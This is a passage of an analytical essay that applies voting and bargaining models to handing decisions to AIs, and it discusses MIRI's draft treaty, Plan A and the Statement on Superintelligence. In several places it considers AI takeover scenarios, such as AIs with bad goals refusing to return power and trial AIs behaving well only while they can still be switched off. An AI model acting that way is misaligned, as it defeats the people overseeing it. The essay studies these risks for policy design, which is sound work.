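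A government could also try to stop the most advanced AIs from being built. It would know where to look, because only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and Scher and colleagues estimate that probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. But a pause by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. A critic of *AI 2040* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow.

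Global institutions are unlikely to do much more at present. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, finds that most of them lack the enforcement mechanisms to limit the power of states and the AI industry.

The actual reversion point is therefore probably already above 0 and rising, but people disagree about how fast. Someone who expects AIs to remain helpers for decades can treat a human-led world as the default for most purposes, while someone who agrees with Kokotajlo cannot.

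### When failing to agree becomes more costly

The reversion point can also get worse without moving along the scale. Scher and colleagues worry that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the world's most powerful technology. Humans would still have the final say, so the world would be close to 0 on the scale, but most people would be much worse off than today. Mass unemployment or a war over AI could have a similar effect.

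Suppose that each of the five blocs expects to lose an extra 20 points if the vote fails, on top of its usual loss. With a reversion point of 0, a bloc with ideal point p used to accept anything up to 2p. Now it accepts anything up to 2p + 20. For a setter at 90, the results change like this:

| Rule | Pivot | Outcome without the extra loss | Outcome with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 30 | 60 | 80 |
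| Four of five | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Even the bloc that wants no transfer votes for 20, because a transfer of 20 is no worse for it than a failed vote. Each extra point of expected loss adds a point to the outcome until the outcome reaches 90. The setter's gain depends on the loss that the pivot expects, so it is just as large if the danger is imaginary. Oregon's school boards had the same advantage as long as voters believed that the schools would close.

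Fear of a failed vote can also help the other side. If the setter is at 0, it can propose a binding agreement to keep the world fully human-led, and all five blocs will vote for it. Even the bloc at 90 will, because it loses 90 under the agreement and 110 without it. When a failed vote added no loss, the setter at 0 had no reason to propose anything, but now it has an urgent reason to make its proposal before a setter at 90 does.

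### When the reversion point has already drifted

This example leaves out the extra loss and assumes that AIs have gradually taken over decisions until the actual reversion point is 50. A setter at 0 wants to return to a fully human-led world. The table shows the result, along with the results for a smaller and a larger drift.

| Reversion point after the drift | Simple majority | Four of five | Unanimity |
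|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |

From 50, a simple majority can get most of the way back, because the pivotal bloc, at 30, accepts anything down to 10. If four blocs or all of them must agree, the setter also needs the bloc at 60, which thinks 50 is already too low and refuses any reduction. The voters may have adopted these strict rules to protect a human-led world, but the rules now prevent them from reversing a transfer that nobody voted for.

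Under the strict rules, the blocs cannot agree to reverse any drift that ends within the core. The core runs from 15 to 60 if four of five blocs must agree, and from 0 to 90 under unanimity. Court rulings that move policy within the core last for the same reason.

If four blocs must agree, a drift to 80 is easier to reverse than a drift to 50, because even the bloc at 60 thinks that 80 is too high. A moderate transfer could therefore last longer than an extreme one, provided that humans can still carry out a decision to take control back. Requiring a supermajority to hand powers to AIs but only a simple majority to take them back could avoid this problem, since the voters could then return from 50 to 10. They would still have to notice the drift and hold a vote, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that they would.

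### Three proposals to change the default

Several groups want to set a default that would apply until governments agree on something else. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a short public appeal, in October 2025. MIRI drafted a full treaty in November 2025. Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, is a detailed scenario from July 2026. All three are about how capable AIs may become, which is a separate but related question to how much AIs may decide.

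| | What holds until somebody changes it | Who can propose a change | Whose consent a change needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban on developing superintelligence | Unspecified | Scientists and the public, with no stated threshold |
| MIRI's draft | A ban on training AIs above a fixed amount of computation | The United States and China, or a technical body for details | Both the United States and China |
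| Plan A | A shared ceiling on capabilities, with new training methods legal until governments ban them | In practice, either of the two governments | Both governments, with other countries counting according to their bargaining power |

The Statement calls for a ban that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. This would give scientists and the public a collective veto each, but the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. If "strong" public support means a simple majority of the five blocs, a setter at 90 can get 60 once the scientists agree. If it means four of five, the setter can get only 30. The vagueness probably makes the Statement easier to sign, since people with different thresholds in mind can all support it, but someone would have to negotiate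 the voting rule later.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computational operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission.

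An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Under the draft's explicit reversion point, the existing rule stands if the two can't agree on a proposed change.

But AIs may become more capable even if the treaty's limit on training stays the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce an AI that had required 27 times as much computation when the treaty began. The treaty also bans the research behind these gains, which should slow them a lot. If progress continued anyway, the Council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either government could refuse. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately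 in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. A government that wanted more capable AIs could therefore make some progress toward them just by withholding its consent.

Any other country could recommend amendments, but the Council wouldn't have to adopt them, and an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. Suppose the United States is at 60 and China at 30. Starting from 0, the two could agree on 60, while a rule requiring the votes of four of the five blocs would allow no more than 30. The bloc at 0 would have no veto, even though the treaty might look like the strictest of the three proposals.

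Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who actually has power over AI. Fewer vetoes also make the treaty easier to adapt, and the Council could admit more members. They answer the charge that their treaty invites authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is much riskier, because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence.

The draft addresses the gap between legal and actual reversion points. A country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act alone to stop them, by sabotage, seizure or, as a last resort, military attack. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against itself.

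A country may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it remains open to attack if it tries to build superintelligence. Leaving would therefore not restore the freedom it had before joining. It is uncertain whether other countries could enforce this. Scher and colleagues themselves mention North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

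### Plan A and its critics

Under Plan A, the United States and China would find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Each could destroy the other's computing capacity if it accepted the loss of its own. AI would keep advancing under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.

In Plan A, a new training method is generally legal until "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, larger training runs may use only techniques from an approved list. In Plan A's 2031 example, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents argue until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

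A critic of *AI 2040* objects that Plan A gives each side the power to wreck the other's economy but no procedure for reaching a decision, which leaves them to argue. International agreements normally narrow what countries can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are supposed to do. The critic doubts that the gap is an accident, because a procedure that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and neither would give a third country the deciding vote.

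Without a procedure, the result depends on what each side would lose if talks broke down, as in Nash's bargaining theory. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and the United States would lose 60 and China 20 from the mutual destruction of AI chips. Under Nash's solution, the United States gets 30 and China 70. The critic worries about a case like this, in which China would lose less because its economy depends less on AI chips. A government that expected to be in the weaker position might never sign.

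One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought even a loose arrangement, with open research and mutual vulnerability, would be much better than the present course. The author also conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, though the United States would then have more. In general, the side falling behind wants a deal more, as the setter model would predict.

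Another commenter pointed out that whoever carries out a plan can change it. The United States and China could keep the parts of Plan A that give them control and drop the privacy protections, and nobody else would have a veto. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AIs and a share of the wealth. The author replied that the other proposed plans carry the same danger, and that having frontier AI companies in several countries would reduce it. A reader of the announcement wondered whether the US government would leave superintelligence to private companies. If it took them over, the main participants in the deal would control the technology as well as the rules.

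Plan A would also end the human-led world. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade that keeps everything "reversible", but Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that around 2040, once people are very sure that AIs are trustworthy, governments would give them the "sovereignty layer". Elected leaders would still set policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them during a coup. This is a partial transfer on the succession scale. Alexander, who doesn't speak for the AI Futures Project, doesn't mention a vote on it.

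He wants a deadline because the deal would probably not last. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Each side might also have hidden up to 1.5 percent of its chips, which the planners think could become dangerous after more than a decade. So by 2040 voters couldn't count on the deal continuing if they rejected the transfer. They would be comparing the transfer with a possible breakdown of the deal, and some who would vote no today might vote yes.

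None of the three proposals limits how many decisions people may hand over to the AIs that remain legal. MIRI's draft explicitly protects the use of existing AIs, and Scher and colleagues say that controls on use would be more invasive than controls on training. In Plan A, AIs can soon do most white-collar jobs, and voters and politicians rely on AI forecasters for advice. Governments pay everyone a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. Kulveit and colleagues warn of something very close to this, a population that lives on payments from a state that no longer needs its work. The dividend would make people rich, and the plan's openness about how companies train AIs might help them notice if the advice became slanted. But by 2040 the world could already be well up the scale, before anyone had proposed giving the AIs control of the missiles.

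## Repeated proposals and a change that cannot be undone

Most of the examples so far end after a single vote, but many real decisions don't. A public pension programme stays in force until the legislature changes it, so each vote also sets the starting point for the next one. Economists call this an endogenous status quo, meaning that the reversion point is whatever the voters last agreed. If voters gave AIs control of the tax system, they would compare the next proposal with a world where AIs already had that control.

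In Baron (1996), *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, members of a legislature propose and vote on a programme session after session, and the programme they last enacted is the status quo each time. If the programme varies along a single line, a version of the median voter result still holds. Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, credit Baron with the first formal study of this kind of bargaining. But in 2004 Tasos Kalandrakis studied players who divide a fixed sum of money and take turns to propose, and according to Ali and colleagues, the outcome is then close to dictatorship by the proposer.

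### Why voters reject changes they like

Suppose two parties must both agree before a spending programme can start or stop. The table shows what the programme is worth to each party in different years, compared with not having it.

| Year | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | +5 | +1 |
| Normal | +3 | −4 |
| Boom | −1 | −6 |

No programme exists yet. This year is a recession, and next year will be normal. Both parties would gain from the programme this year, but once it exists, A will refuse to end it next year. B would gain 1 now and lose 4 later, so it votes no. If the programme expired automatically after a year, B would vote yes.

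The same thing happens in reverse when the programme already exists. In a boom both parties would rather stop it, but A keeps it because, if a normal year follows, B will refuse to bring it back and A would lose 3. Each party has a further reason to block a change because the other may block its reversal.

In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) analyse bargaining of this kind when preferences change over time. They find that players disagree more often than they would if the reversion point were fixed from outside. If the players care enough about the future, they may never agree, even if their preferences are almost identical. Dziuda and Loeper use this to explain why legislators can be slow to respond to economic shocks.

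An expiry date removes some of the fear. Senator Dianne Feinstein called the expiry provisions in the tax cuts that the US Congress passed under George W. Bush in 2001 and 2003 "critical to my decision to support this legislation". Congress later extended the cuts, as Ali and colleagues note, so a temporary measure can last longer than its supporters expected.

Repeated votes can also lead voters to protect one another. In an example from Diermeier and Fong, a setter and two voters, here called Dana and Evan, divide 10 units. The setter currently has 3, Dana 3 and Evan 4. The setter also votes, so a proposal needs only one other vote to pass. If the vote is final, the setter can take 7, leave Dana with 3 and give Evan nothing. Dana loses nothing, so she agrees.

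If the setter can make another proposal, Dana should refuse a division that leaves Evan with nothing. If she accepted, Evan would have no reason to oppose a later proposal that gives all 10 units to the setter, and Dana would end up with nothing too. She will only accept a division that leaves Evan with at least 3, so the setter gets 4 and the voters get 3 each.

The right to propose again makes the setter worse off, so the setter would like to give it up. The result depends on the assumption that the units are indivisible, which Diermeier and Fong think is harmless because real budgets also have a smallest unit.

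### A setter who can keep proposing until a deadline

Ali and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, mainly because their setter faces a known last round. Suppose three voters have 30 units each and a setter, who cannot vote, has none. A proposal needs two votes to pass. The setter has three rounds, and voters vote yes if they would neither gain nor lose.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
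|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| After round 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

In the last round the setter can always take everything from one voter, because the other two lose nothing by agreeing. With two rounds left, she can do this twice. So if the voters rejected her first proposal, Voter 1 would end up with 30 and the other two with nothing. If they accept it, all three end up with nothing. Only Voter 1 is worse off under the proposal, so the other two let it through.

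The general theorem uses a condition called manipulability, which holds if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another outcome that the setter and a majority of voters both prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that if a decision is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, or gets as close to it as she likes when the possible outcomes are continuous. If the decision isn't manipulable, she can't do this from some starting points.

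Dividing money meets the condition. Unless the setter already has everything, she can take something from one voter and share it with the others. The earlier example with a human-led world, full succession and the partial arrangements A and B meets it too. A majority prefers B to the human-led world, A to B, and full succession to A, so the setter always has a next step toward full succession.

The outcome in that example depends heavily on how the setter may propose:

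| What the setter may do | Outcome, starting from a human-led world |
|---|---|
| Make one proposal | B |
| Commit in advance to a fixed list of proposals | A |
| Choose each proposal as she goes, with a last round after three or more | Full succession |
| Choose each proposal as she goes, with no last round | B |

Older models assumed a fixed list of proposals, which made voters who look ahead seem fairly safe. A setter who can respond to each vote does better, even though she can't commit to anything. Here, a rule that made her publish the whole list and stick to it would therefore prevent full succession, although two of the three voters would still prefer the human-led world to A.

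Without a last round, the voters stop at B. A majority prefers A to B, but A would lead to full succession, which a majority likes less than B. So the voters refuse A, much as Dana refuses a division that leaves her no worse off today. Ali and colleagues show that the setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single proposal, and never does worse with more rounds before a deadline. The setter therefore has a reason to invent a deadline, for example by creating a crisis or attaching her proposal to a bill that must pass by a certain date.

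Decisions about AI have no natural last vote, so voters may be safer than the theorem suggests. A fixed date for a handover, like the one around 2040 that Alexander describes in Plan A, could create a last vote if a single body controlled the proposals until then.

### Where the setter's power ends

Changing one voter's ranking can sometimes stop the setter from reaching full succession. In the example with A and B, Voter 3 ranks full succession just above A. If Voter 3 swaps those two, a majority prefers A to full succession, and the setter cannot move the outcome beyond A in any number of rounds. Voters 1 and 3 would still be worse off than under the human-led world, which both prefer to A. If a majority preferred the human-led world to every alternative, no proposal would pass.

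On a single line with single-peaked preferences, the condition fails almost everywhere. Any outcome between the median voter's ideal point and the setter's is stuck, because every move the setter likes leads away from the median. So in the five-bloc example, a setter at 90 could move the outcome from 0 to 60 but no further.

With two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. A company that wanted AI to have more control over both the economy and the law than any voter did would be in that position. With three dimensions, if each person's loss depends on the straight-line distance from their ideal point, the condition almost always holds and the voters lose this protection, even when they nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something extreme. A setter with a proposal on one or two issues can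 gain by adding another issue that is already settled the way she wants.

A veto for the bloc at 0 stops the setter however many rounds she has. If she can also move money between voters, a supermajority rule short of unanimity only delays her. When a proposal needs q votes out of n, she needs at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. With five blocs, that is three rounds if three must agree and five if four must. A rule requiring 99 votes out of 100 could delay her for up to 100 rounds, which might be a long time in a parliament but very little for negotiators who use AIs to draft and vote on proposals.

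Voters could also agree to vote as blocs, which might make it harder for the setter to play them off against each other. Ali and colleagues leave open how much this would help.

### Rewards and punishments

In these models, the setter decides each proposal without regard to how people voted before. Dahm and Glazer (2015), in *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting*, let her base proposals on past votes and show that she can then get unanimous approval for a policy that hurts every voter.

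The basic case has three legislators, a setter with no vote, and two votes taken a period apart. Each proposal costs a dollar, and each legislator pays a third of it in tax. If a proposal fails, nobody pays. In the second vote the setter needs the support of two legislators, so she gives each of them a third of a dollar, which covers their tax, and keeps the last third.

In the first vote, the proposer keeps the whole dollar and warns that anyone who votes no will be left out of the second deal. Each legislator expects the other two to vote yes, so he expects the proposal to pass and his tax to be the same however he votes. If he votes yes, he has a two-in-three chance of a third of a dollar later, worth about 22 cents. Otherwise he gets nothing. So all three vote yes, and each loses 33 cents in the first period.

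The setter loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because she needs only two of the legislators in the second vote and doesn't care which two. The threat also doesn't have to be very reliable. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, had a reputation for punishing opponents, but later research found that he did not consistently do so through his committee appointments. Dahm and Glazer point out that both can be true, because even a small chance of a reward is enough to win a legislator's vote when that vote probably won't change the result.

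The setter has to pay more when a legislator's vote is decisive. If legislators value the second period as much as the first, she must offer each of them a sixth of a dollar to be sure of winning the first vote, which is still only half of what the policy costs them. Voting one after another therefore helps the legislators, because the last to vote know whether their votes matter. A secret ballot gives them limited help, because if some legislators may lose their seats, the setter can threaten to favour newcomers next time unless the first vote is unanimous, and she doesn't need to know who voted no.

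Legislators who expect to vote many times can also agree to reject exploitative proposals and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Dahm and Glazer show that this can work if further votes are likely enough, but the same legislators might instead approve every such proposal until the last one.

A vote on giving powers to AIs could involve this sort of pressure. Under Plan A, for example, whoever controlled other countries' access to AIs could hint that countries voting against a transfer would get access last. A country that expected the transfer to pass anyway would then have little reason to vote no, and a large recorded majority would be a poor measure of how many countries wanted it.

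But the setter needs to have something left to give. Dahm and Glazer find that she loses this power if the first policy becomes the next default, since she would not want to change a policy that already gives her everything. She also loses it if the second vote must be unanimous, because she can't leave anyone out. So the method suits a partial transfer of decisions to AIs better than a complete one. A government that proposed to hand over every important decision could not credibly promise later favours unless the AIs agreed to honour its promises.

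### Succession in small steps

On a single scale, small steps are a poor strategy for the setter, although people who worry about succession often expect it to come in small steps, each of which looks modest compared with the last. In the example of the five blocs, with a setter at 90, simple majority rule and a human-led world at 0, a single bold proposal gets her 60. If she asks for 10 points at a time, the bloc at 30 approves 10, 20 and 30 and then refuses 40, because it already has what it wants. Each step improves the reversion point for this pivotal bloc, so the setter loses her advantage.

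Small steps take the setter further if they also change what the blocs want. People may come to trust AIs that have done well, or they may forget how to do the work themselves. Suppose every bloc's ideal point rises by 5 points with each 10-point step. The pivot's ideal point starts at 30 and reaches 60 just as the world does, so the steps stop there. If ideal points rise by 8 points per step instead, the pivot always wants to go further and the setter reaches 90.

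Voters who saw this coming might refuse the first step. By its present views, the bloc at 30 would lose 60 points in a world at 90 and only 30 in a fully human-led one. It would like to stop at 10 or 20, but it can't rely on its future self to stop there. The bloc may look irrational or stubborn to people who see only the current proposal, although it understands the situation quite well. The setter loses too, because she can't get even the small transfer that both of them want.

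An expiry date might solve this, but Romer and Rosenthal's warning about zero-base budgeting suggests a drawback. If a transfer to 30 is permanent, it becomes the reversion point, and the bloc at 30 can reject any increase. If it lapses after ten years, the reversion point goes back to 0, and a setter at 90 can again demand 60 as a condition of renewal. Voters could avoid this by letting someone other than the setter propose a renewal on the old terms.

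Dana's reasoning applies to partial transfers as well. Suppose a bloc doesn't mind whether another country keeps the ability to run its own courts, army and power grid without AIs. The bloc might still want to preserve that ability, because a country that has already given everything up has no reason to vote against the next transfer.

### When a transfer can't be reversed

In all these models, voters can in principle return to an earlier outcome if enough of them want to. Full succession might remove that possibility. If AIs decide everything, a return would need their consent, whatever the constitution says about elections. The AIs would then be veto players, and the humans who approved the transfer would have lost their own veto.

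Diermeier and Fong expect setters to be stronger when a decision is irrevocable, such as an invasion, a currency union or an international treaty. Voters who will never vote on the issue again have no future bargaining position to protect, so they have no reason to defend each other's interests. In a final vote on succession, the setter could likewise form a majority from the voters who require the fewest concessions and ignore everyone else.

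The point of no return may also come well before 100. AIs that controlled the courts and the armed forces could probably take the remaining decisions for themselves, and nobody may know in advance which transfer would make this possible. Suppose the bloc at 30 is considering a move from 0 to 50. If the world stays at 50, the bloc loses 20 rather than the 30 it loses at 0. If the world goes on to 100, it loses 70. The bloc should accept only if the chance of going on to 100 is at most one in five. It should reject a move to 60 if there is any chance of going on to 100, because it would be indifferent to that move even if the world stayed at 60.

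Some people who wrote about handoffs in 2026 think AIs might hand power back. AIs with a limited task, such as ending a period of acute danger, might return control once they had finished it. They might also return it if they discovered that humans had exaggerated the danger that led to the handoff. On this view, humans shouldn't dismantle their institutions during a handoff, because they may need them again.

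One reply is that keeping the institutions isn't enough, because a parliament can survive on paper while its members lose the ability to govern. Suppose officials spend ten years reading AI proposals, answering questions about their values and approving the results. They would still be involved, but they would not have to come up with the options themselves, choose between them under pressure or deal with the consequences. The most difficult decisions would probably go to the AIs first, and these are the ones that teach people judgement. The officials might sound competent for years after losing the ability to do the work.

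A successful handoff would make the loss of skills worse, because nothing would go wrong to reveal it, and paying people to practise skills nobody uses would look like waste. I think this describes the incentives correctly, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent.

 AIs that sincerely wanted to return power could spend years retraining people before they did so.

The bigger difficulty is that the AIs would decide whether to return power. Voters would most want power back if the AIs turned out to have bad goals, and AIs with bad goals are generally the least likely to return it. Some might, if they were honest enough to admit the problem, but voters can't rely on this unless they already trust the AIs a good deal.

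### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a value of its own because a human-led world can choose succession later, while a world run by AIs may not be able to go back. As an invented example, suppose succession would be worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, and a human-led world is worth 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so a voter who had to make a final choice today should choose succession.

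Now suppose that waiting reduces the payoff by 5 and reveals whether succession would be good. Humans then go ahead and gain 100 if it would be good, and otherwise stay as they are. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, nearly three times as much as acting now. The advantage grows as the bad outcome gets worse. If it were −1,000 instead of −100, acting now would be worth −340, and waiting would still be worth 55.

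The possibility that AIs would hand power back makes acting now more attractive, but waiting is still better unless they are nearly certain to do so. Suppose a bad succession is a loss of 10 if the AIs return control and 100 if they don't. With an even chance of a return, acting now is worth 38. It matches the 55 from waiting only if the chance of a return is about 97 percent.

The calculation assumes that humans will act on what they learn. But the rules that protect a human-led world might also block a succession that everyone had good reason to want. If a veto player would block a good succession four times in five, the chance of gaining 100 falls from 0.6 to 0.12, and waiting is worth only 12 − 5 = 7. Acting now is worth 20, so it would then be better. Waiting is better only if a good succession has at least a 42 percent chance of passing.

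This matters most for someone who can act before the veto applies, such as a company that can put its own AIs in charge without permission. If the company expects a future treaty body to refuse everything, it has a reason to move first. A veto expected to block every proposal can therefore cause the early, irreversible decision it was meant to prevent. A veto player who wants others to wait has to convince them that good evidence would change its vote.

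Waiting may also reveal less than the example assumes, though it doesn't have to reveal much to be worthwhile. If humans would still go ahead after learning nothing, a more than one-in-eight chance of settling the question is enough. But Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions which defer to the status quo can stop a society from learning whether an innovation is any good. For example, humans won't learn how well AIs govern if no AI is ever allowed to govern anything.

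Manski suggests diversifying, which means trying an innovation on part of the population and adjusting that share as results come in. For AIs, that could mean letting them run some hospitals, towns or agencies, with people ready to take over again. Such trials would show a lot about the AIs' competence but less about their trustworthiness, because an AI that people can still switch off has a reason to behave well that it would lose after a full transfer.

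## Proposals that the voters cannot judge

Voters in the earlier examples knew what each proposal would do, or at least the odds. Voters on AI succession probably wouldn't know this, and the company or AI that wrote the plan could understand it far better than the people whose consent it needed.

Voters can do much worse when they can't judge a proposal. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which one body controls the proposals, and found that under some conditions any uncertainty among voters leaves them with only the status quo or the setter's favourite policy. In the five-bloc example, a setter at 90 offered 60 because the pivot would have rejected anything higher. But a setter has no reason to make that concession if voters can't tell a moderate proposal from an extreme one.

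Usually, though, voters can judge some proposals and not others. *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, a preprint by the economists Nageeb Ali, Maximilian Mihm and Lucas Siga, analyses this case using proofs and worked examples rather than data. Its illustrations are treaties, mergers and corporate investments, so applying it to AI succession is an extrapolation.

### Eight plans and one proposal

Suppose a company has eight workable plans for giving AIs more authority and needs a minister's consent to carry out any of them. The company knows what each plan would lead to. It proposes one, and the minister never sees the other seven. If she says no, the world stays human-led, which is worth 0 to each of them.

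A plan worth x to the company is worth 2 − x to the minister. Each plan's x is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The average plan therefore benefits both sides. About 86 percent of plans benefit both, and the rest, with x above 2, benefit the company and harm the minister.

If the minister could never evaluate a plan, the company would always propose its favourite. The best of eight draws averages 2.72, so she would lose 0.72 on average by agreeing. She should therefore refuse. If she could always evaluate it, the company would propose its favourite among the plans that help her, and she would agree.

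In the example she can evaluate the proposal one time in four, and the company doesn't know when. Say its favourite plan is worth 3 to the company but would leave her worse off by 1, and the best plan that helps them both is worth 1.5 to the company. If she approves whatever she can't evaluate, the favourite passes three times in four and brings the company 2.25 on average, compared with a certain 1.5 from the milder plan. The company would therefore propose its favourite often enough that she would lose on average by approving blindly.

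But if she rejected every plan she couldn't evaluate, the company would gain nothing by cherry-picking. It would propose only plans that help her, and she would then do better to approve them. Ali, Mihm and Siga prove that the game has only one equilibrium. In this example, the equilibrium probability that the minister approves a plan she can't evaluate is about 0.17. Because she is this sceptical, cherry-picking is worthwhile only if the company's favourite is worth at least about three times as much as the milder plan. With plans worth 3 and 1.5, the company now expects 0.38 from its favourite and 0.57 from the milder one, so it proposes the milder one.

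The company proposes a plan that benefits both sides in about 84 percent of cases, but only 34 percent of its proposals pass. About 21 percent of proposals pass because the minister can see that the plan is good, and 13 percent pass because the minister approves without knowing whether it is.

She refuses often even though five proposals in six are good. Under these payoffs, she gains only about 0.5 on average from a good proposal, because the company keeps most of the benefit, and loses about 2.5 from a cherry-picked one. She would therefore only break even by approving blindly, so she loses nothing on average by refusing.

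| How the company chooses a plan | Proposals that pass | Company's payoff | Minister's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| However it likes | 34% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Under a binding promise to propose only plans that help both | nearly all | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| At random from its eight plans | about 97% | 0.90 | 1.03 |

Any plan that passes gives the two sides a combined payoff of 2, so the whole difference in their combined payoff comes from the proposals that fail. The company would gain about 55 percent by leaving the choice to chance.

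### Why good proposals fail

In the setter model, a pivot votes no only if the proposal is worse for it than the reversion point. In this example, the company offers something better for both sides, and the human-led world survives anyway in just over half of all cases. If a human-led world lasted because people kept rejecting succession plans, that would be weak evidence that the plans were bad and equally weak evidence of prejudice or status quo bias, since the minister has neither.

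Ali, Mihm and Siga see something like this in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated it without consulting the Senate. Critics suspected that its promise of mutual defence was meant to move power from Congress to the president, and Wilson's refusal to rewrite the clause made them more suspicious. The senators also objected to what the treaty said, so the episode illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

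The model assumes that an average plan would benefit the minister. Someone who expects most forms of AI succession to be harmful has a simpler reason to refuse, and should refuse even a randomly chosen plan. The minister rejects more of the plans she can't evaluate when she is more averse to risk or when the company is more willing to take risks. Most voters would probably be more cautious than the minister in the example if nobody could reverse the transfer.

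### Better information, promises and menus

Suppose the minister hires experts and can now evaluate half of the proposals instead of a quarter. The share that passes doubles to about 68 percent, and both payoffs double. The company still cherry-picks in 16 percent of cases. But because the minister is now more likely to notice, she can approve about half of the proposals she can't evaluate without tempting the company to cherry-pick more.

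A developer therefore has a reason to educate the people who regulate it, but only up to a point. Once the minister can evaluate about two-thirds of proposals, she approves all those she cannot evaluate, so further scrutiny only catches more of the plans that the developer hoped she would approve unexamined. The Statement on Superintelligence would require broad scientific consensus, which in effect gives scientists the job of evaluating proposals for everyone else. This helps if the scientists want what the public wants and have the same information as the developers.

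The company could also promise to propose only plans that help both sides. As the table shows, this would more than double its payoff, but the minister often couldn't tell whether it had kept the promise. And if the company has many plans and she can rarely evaluate them, it does better by promising a mixture with just enough harmful plans that she would break even by approving every proposal without evaluating it.

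Anyone can watch a lottery, so a random draw looks easier to verify. Somebody still has to decide which plans go into it, though, and a company could cherry-pick by filling it with its own favourites.

The minister could instead commit to approving only plans she can evaluate. The company would then propose a plan that helps her whenever it had one. Her payoff would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13, while the company's would fall from 0.58 to about 0.37. Only a quarter of proposals would pass. The rule would be hard to keep, because each plan she rejected would almost certainly have been good for her.

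Another remedy is to require the company to offer a choice. In US federal hiring, the "rule of three" long gave managers three candidates for a job. If the minister can never evaluate anything, requiring two options helps because the company must offer its second favourite plan alongside its favourite. She then agrees when the company has up to six plans, instead of up to three.

With eight plans and a one-in-four chance that she can evaluate them, the same rule backfires. The company can offer one plan that helps her, for when she understands the options, and one that mainly helps itself. She refuses whenever she can't tell them apart, so the approval rate falls from 34 percent to roughly 25 percent. When the company has very many plans, the menu must include at least 37 percent of them to win her trust.

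Menus work much better if the voter understands the options and the proposer lacks information. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who doesn't know the ideal point of a voter with a veto. Suppose the proposer wants 100 on the succession scale, the reversion point is 0, and the voter's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the proposer's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 100, its best single offer is about 67, which the voter rejects one time in three.

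The setter does better by offering every point from 0 to 100 and letting the pivot choose. The average transfer rises from 44 to 50, and the pivot always gets exactly what he or she wants. Kartik and colleagues prove that no other arrangement serves the setter better when higher ideal points are no more likely than lower ones. If the setter expects the pivot to be more sympathetic, it offers less choice because it is less worried about a veto.

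This result assumes that the pivot knows his or her ideal point and what each option would do. A voter may be sure that AIs should run hospitals but not armies, and still be unable to tell which of a hundred legal drafts would have that effect.

### When the proposer controls the evidence

Whether better information protects the minister depends on who decides what she learns. In Kim, Kim and Van Weelden's *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), a proposer designs the test that will inform the veto player and must report the result truthfully.

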